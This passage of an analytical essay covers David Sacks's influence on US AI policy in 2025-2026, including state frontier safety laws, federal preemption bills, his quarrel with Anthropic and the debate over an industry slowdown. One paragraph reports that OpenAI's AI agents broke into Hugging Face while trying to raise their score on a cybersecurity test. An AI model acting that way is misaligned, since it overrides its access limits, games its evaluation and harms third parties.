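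In New York, by contrast, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after Trump's order, having negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill the following spring. If the order was meant to frighten Democratic states out of regulating frontier models, it failed in these two. The threats seem to have worked best where Republicans controlled the legislature and had reasons to stay on good terms with the president. The table may understate the campaign's effect, because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to introduce.

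### The case for a single standard

At the December signing, Trump said that companies could not be expected to get "50 different approvals from 50 different states", but the frontier laws require developers to publish a plan and report what goes wrong, not to get approval. Sacks spoke of 50 states "running in 50 different directions", and according to the order, start-ups suffered most. The concern about start-ups applies much less to frontier laws, which place their main duties on large companies. HB 286 reserved its heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million a year.

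A better argument for national rules is that a company trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up setting policy for people who don't vote there. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that a state office in Sacramento or Albany would struggle to obtain. It makes sense for the national government to be in charge of preventing AI catastrophes.

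State lawmakers reply that a national standard has to exist before it can replace anything. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that states had been the "backstop" on technology while Congress stalled. The frontier laws are also fairly similar because legislators copied one another's thresholds and deadlines, so a developer that complies with California's law has already done much of what New York's requires. This weakens the claim that a patchwork of state laws is holding back the largest companies. It also means they would lose little under a federal law that copied the states, so the dispute is mostly about what the federal law would contain.

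### From a ban to a bargain

On 20 March 2026, six days before Sacks left, the White House published the legislative framework that the December order had required him and Kratsios to prepare. It recommended that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard", but someone in Congress still had to write a bill. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

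Sen. Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, was now willing to preempt some state laws in exchange for federal requirements. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes her draft, the Trump America AI Act, as a sweeping mixture of AI rules and changes to internet liability. The bill would preempt state rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models. It would also require developers to write plans for managing those risks and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security, according to a summary from her office.

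Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed requiring more of AI developers in exchange for preemption. Their Great American AI Act, released as a discussion draft on 4 June, would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but left states free to regulate how people use AI. The draft required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day. It also required them to hire CAISI-licensed auditors to check whether they followed their frameworks and whether the frameworks were good enough. These terms come from the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office.

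This would have been only a partial defeat for frontier safety. Trahan's office said that the laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing these laws and preempting them. Other state laws would have been overridden without a close replacement, including California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

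Critics focused on the boundary between developing a model and using it. A rule that a chatbot must not encourage self-harm could count as regulating either, depending on whether the company meets it during training or afterwards. In a June letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". Carson objected that the draft turned a floor for state rules into a ceiling.

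On 23 July, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, drawn from the June draft. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. It would leave in place state protections for minors, general consumer law, and rules for the people and businesses that use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the preemption clause.

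The federal powers in the bargain grew at the same time. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and for a renewable 90 days on a final one. Violations could cost $10 million a day. No state frontier law described here gives a government that power. In May, Sacks had objected even to a voluntary review that might one day become mandatory.

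Senators Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting a similar bill that would override state AI laws, require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes these terms from a Reuters report based on aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. No text was public. By the end of September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that a committee vote would have to wait for the session between the November election and the new Congress.

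Sacks played little visible part in these bills. The March framework put the administration's request in writing, but members of Congress chose the audits, the fines and the emergency powers. Obernolte and Trahan needed support from both parties, and a bill that only removed state rules had already failed twice.

After the November election, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects Democrats to hold both chambers of Congress from January. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later step. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. On 19 November, Trahan published a plan for what she calls "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal law and override weaker ones. Companies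 would surely go to court over which laws count as more protective.

Any such bill would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hopes this will push Democrats towards lighter rules. It could just as easily result in no federal law, which would leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act in place.

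## How did AI companies and safety advocates respond?

Most AI companies liked the policies Sacks argued for, at least until spring 2026. Anthropic was the main exception, and Sacks attacked it repeatedly. AI safety advocates lost much of their access to the federal government and put more effort into state legislatures, alliances with populist conservatives, and elections.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

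On 14 October 2025 Sacks replied on X to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of where AI was heading. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company shapes rules to serve itself and burden its rivals. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

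Amodei answered a week later that Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan, and that California's SB 53, which the company supported, spared firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The second point is a good reply to the concern about start-ups, but it doesn't settle the charge of regulatory capture, because a rule can spare small companies and still benefit one large company more than another.

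In June 2026 Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for the technology. He wanted mandatory testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and he wanted the government to have the legal power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compared his proposal to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that generics never reach the market.

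The comparison fits open models best, because their developers give the weights away and may have little revenue to pay for tests. Sacks defended open models on his podcast in July, saying that branding Chinese ones as stolen technology would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". As examples, he said that the American start-ups Cursor and Thinking Machines had both built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026).

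In August, Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. Amodei replied that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tried hard to write proposals that would slow down the frontier companies (Fortune, 2026).

By autumn, Sacks and Amodei were arguing partly about how much training computation should make a model a "frontier" model under federal legislation. Sacks wrote in October that a bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress, and that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected that the bill treated any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as a frontier model,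 and repeated the objection on 30 November after Amodei again called for federal legislation. The leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times that threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

Sacks has a point about the threshold. At typical efficiency, 10^25 operations take roughly seven million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. At $2 to $3 an hour, that costs $14 million to $21 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford but a hobbyist could not. Biden's order and SB 53 both set the threshold ten times higher. But Congress could fix the problem by changing the number or adding a revenue test, so the objection applies to the bill's reach, not to mandatory safety rules in general.

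Amodei's November proposals had five parts, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists:

1. Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
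3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic's proposals would all bind the company too, which counts against the simplest version of the regulatory capture charge. The speed limits would stop the leading company from pulling further ahead but might also stop others from catching up. Karpf, who wants more regulation of the industry, noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Terry wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside the company.

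### Can companies just slow down by themselves?

Sacks made his most developed argument in September, in reply to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei had written that AI was now speeding up its own development, and that companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep pace. He said Anthropic would let outside evaluators in immediately, but that companies would have to coordinate to limit the speed of the whole industry. He wanted the government to protect them from antitrust law while they did.

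Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without government involvement. He wrote that they were at the frontier, so if they feared superintelligence, the simplest answer was "for you to agree not to build it". He argued that they already had reasons to be careful, because companies lose business over bad products and injured people can sue. In his view, they therefore needed neither an antitrust waiver, which would let them "form a cartel", nor an approval process that superseded product liability (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

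Sacks developed the argument in interviews on 14 September. In the Bloomberg interview, as summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he agreed with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, that companies releasing unsafe AI could face civil or even criminal cases. He thought the companies were bargaining over a duty they already owed. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

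An agreement between rivals to hold back their products is the kind of conduct antitrust law exists to stop. On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged harm to paying subscribers. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including one by OpenAI's Sam Altman that his company would not wait for a waiver.

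A complaint contains only allegations, and several chief executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of a deal. But private plaintiffs can sue whatever the White House thinks, and those who win can normally collect three times their losses. An adviser's assurance that no waiver is needed gives little protection against such lawsuits.

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Sharing methods for testing a model is much safer legally than agreeing when to release one. Sacks is probably right that companies can do a lot together without an antitrust waiver, but probably wrong that they can safely agree on how fast to develop AI. The administration shared his suspicion of the companies' request for an exemption, calling it "moat-digging", according to Law360's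 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

A company can legally slow down alone, but its rivals may then take its customers. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Vanderpool).

Product liability can work fairly well when a product hurts one identifiable person, and families have sued over chatbots they blame for children's deaths. But it works badly for catastrophes. Amodei feared that a swarm of AI agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and no court can make a company pay more than it has. A victim would also have to trace the harm to a particular model, which is hard if hackers were using it.

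American courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product. From 9 December 2026, the European Union treats it as one under strict liability, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. Constantin presents this as the choice Sacks recommends. But Europe also has the AI Act, which puts safety duties on the developers of the most capable models, so it combines liability with regulation.

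Sacks's worry that approval might replace liability has some basis. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked many state lawsuits over its safety. But a year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over an approved drug. Congress can avoid the problem by stating in the law that people may still sue. None of the five principles Stanton lists would shield companies from lawsuits.

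The argument also fits poorly with what Sacks said about China. In June he warned that overregulation could erase a US lead of only six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). A voluntary slowdown would use up the same lead. Perhaps he doubted that the companies would slow down.

Sacks did accept some rules. He told Bloomberg that standards for transparency and auditing were a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of AI companies. That position puts him fairly close to the members of Congress who want mandatory audits. He had doubts about METR, a non-profit that tests models and that Amodei had named as a possible evaluator.

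### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon did Anthropic more direct damage than Sacks did, over a different issue. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company let the military use its model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts defence contractors' use of its products, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude.

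Courts have disagreed about Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. In August, a court in California ruled that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In September, a federal appeals court upheld another version, issued under a different law.

Hegseth drove the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, along with Trump and Emil Michael, who handled the negotiations. Sacks's months of criticism may have made it easier for officials to treat the company as an opponent. But the dispute was over contract terms, and it would probably have happened even if Sacks had never mentioned Anthropic.

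### What the other companies wanted

| Company | On regulation | On slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked for relief from state laws in 2025; favoured voluntary testing in May 2026 | Paused training after a security breach; Altman welcomed Amodei's plan |
| Google | Asked for federal law to override state rules in 2025 | DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded publicly to Amodei; its head of AI safety signed the July statement |
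| Meta | Funded super PACs against state rules | Its chief scientist signed the July statement |
| xAI | Sued over Colorado's AI Act | Musk welcomed Amodei's plan |
| Nvidia | Lobbied against limits on chip exports | Jensen Huang played down the risks |

The companies' positions changed with their circumstances. OpenAI had wanted lighter rules in 2025, but Kahn reported that it and Anthropic both favoured the voluntary testing in the order that Trump declined to sign in May. By June, executives who had backed deregulation were calling Trump's case-by-case interventions worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to a Politico report cited in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). Sacks had helped to prevent formal rules, and once Mythos alarmed officials, companies found that they could face restrictions without any rules to appeal to.

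Companies that changed their safety practices because of Sacks are much harder to find. OpenAI paused model training in the summer of 2026, but it did so because its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

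That autumn, Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, as *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve future ones, and delayed its next training run from November to January. These steps were roughly what Sacks had told companies to do, but Amodei had promised the evaluators before Sacks replied, and he gave his own reasons for the delay.

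The strongest evidence that Sacks may have weakened safety practice is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's reasons included competition from other developers and a federal policy climate that prioritized competitiveness. Sacks helped create that climate, but the competition would have existed without him.

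### From federal agencies to the states

Under Biden, safety researchers could work through the federal government. In February 2024 the Commerce Department created a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups to support its new AI Safety Institute. In April it made Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, the institute's head of AI safety.

Advocates were also working on state laws before Trump picked Sacks. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Encode, a youth advocacy group, co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which would have made frontier developers guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, more than two months before Sacks was picked. Encode later co-sponsored SB 53. The loss of Biden's order made state laws more valuable to these groups.

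The attempts to override state AI laws brought safety advocates allies. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general opposed the proposed moratorium. When Republicans tried again that autumn, more than 200 lawmakers signed a letter opposing the effort and nearly 40 attorneys general sent another, according to a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media also campaigned against the moratorium because it threatened state rules on chatbots and social media.

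Populist conservatives also called for limits on AI for reasons of their own, including distrust of Silicon Valley. In October 2025 Steve Bannon signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extinction risks, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that it was safe. In May 2026, days before the cancelled signing of the draft order, he and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter organised by Humans First, a conservative group, urging the president to require testing and approval of powerful models before release. This went much further than the voluntary scheme in the draft order, and Trump did not grant the request.

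Government testing of AI models before release was popular with Republican voters. In a poll the Future of Life Institute published the same week, 79% of them favoured it and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, and few people would oppose blocking a national security threat. But Gallup found similar support in spring 2025, when 80% of Americans, including 79% of Republicans, wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

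### Election money

In August 2025, technology investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). That November it began a $10 million campaign to get Congress to override state AI laws. Nathan Leamer, who runs its advocacy arm, argued that existing laws on fraud and product liability were enough. Sacks would make a similar argument in September 2026.

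| Group | Main backers | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale | $125 million raised in 2025 |
| Meta's super PACs | Meta | $65 million by early 2026 |
| Public First and its super PACs | Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February 2026 | Initial target of $50 million |

Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, former members of Congress from opposite parties, founded Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry's groups had nearly four times as much money as Public First initially aimed to raise. Sacks agreed with one industry group, Leading the Future, about state laws, but he didn't run it. NBC News reported in 2025 that the group had annoyed White House officials, partly because a former aide to the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer helped lead it.

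One of the group's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Its advertisements attacked his past work for Palantir, whose software immigration authorities use, although one of the group's donors co-founded Palantir. The group evidently thought immigration would hurt Bores more in a Democratic primary than his support for AI regulation would. Bores presented regulation as good for business, telling TechCrunch that the AI that wins in the market "is going to be trustworthy AI".

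In the November 2026 midterms, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters had signaled that they were "unhappy about AI". She may be right, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and people had many other reasons to vote against Republicans. Leading the Future backed candidates from both parties, so a Democratic Congress is not necessarily a defeat for it. Schumer's spokesperson has promised to make AI "a top priority", which suggests that Democratic leaders at least think the issue helps them.

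### Did Sacks unite his opponents?

Most members of the coalition against Sacks had reasons to object to the AI industry before he attracted their attention. In October 2024, before Sacks had a government job, a mother in Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death. Residents fought data centres over electricity, water and noise. Most voters already supported Biden's safety rules in 2023.

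Bannon had opposed Sacks for months, but his letter demanding mandatory testing came only a few weeks after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, so Mythos explains the letter's timing better than Sacks does. Michael Kleinman, who leads US policy at the Future of Life Institute, gave Kahn a similar account. He said that people wanted safeguards when they saw AI affecting "their lives, their kids, and their communities", and that pressure would grow because other dangerous models would follow Mythos.

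The campaign against state laws gave these groups something to oppose together. A parent worried about chatbots, a governor protecting his state's powers and a researcher worried about extinction want quite different laws, and normally they would lobby for them separately. A moratorium threatened all of those laws at once. Congressional Republicans and the industry would have pushed for one without Sacks, so he was only partly responsible for the alliance. He probably mattered more from November 2025, when the leaked order gave his office a central role and populists who already disliked Silicon Valley could blame a venture capitalist in the White House.
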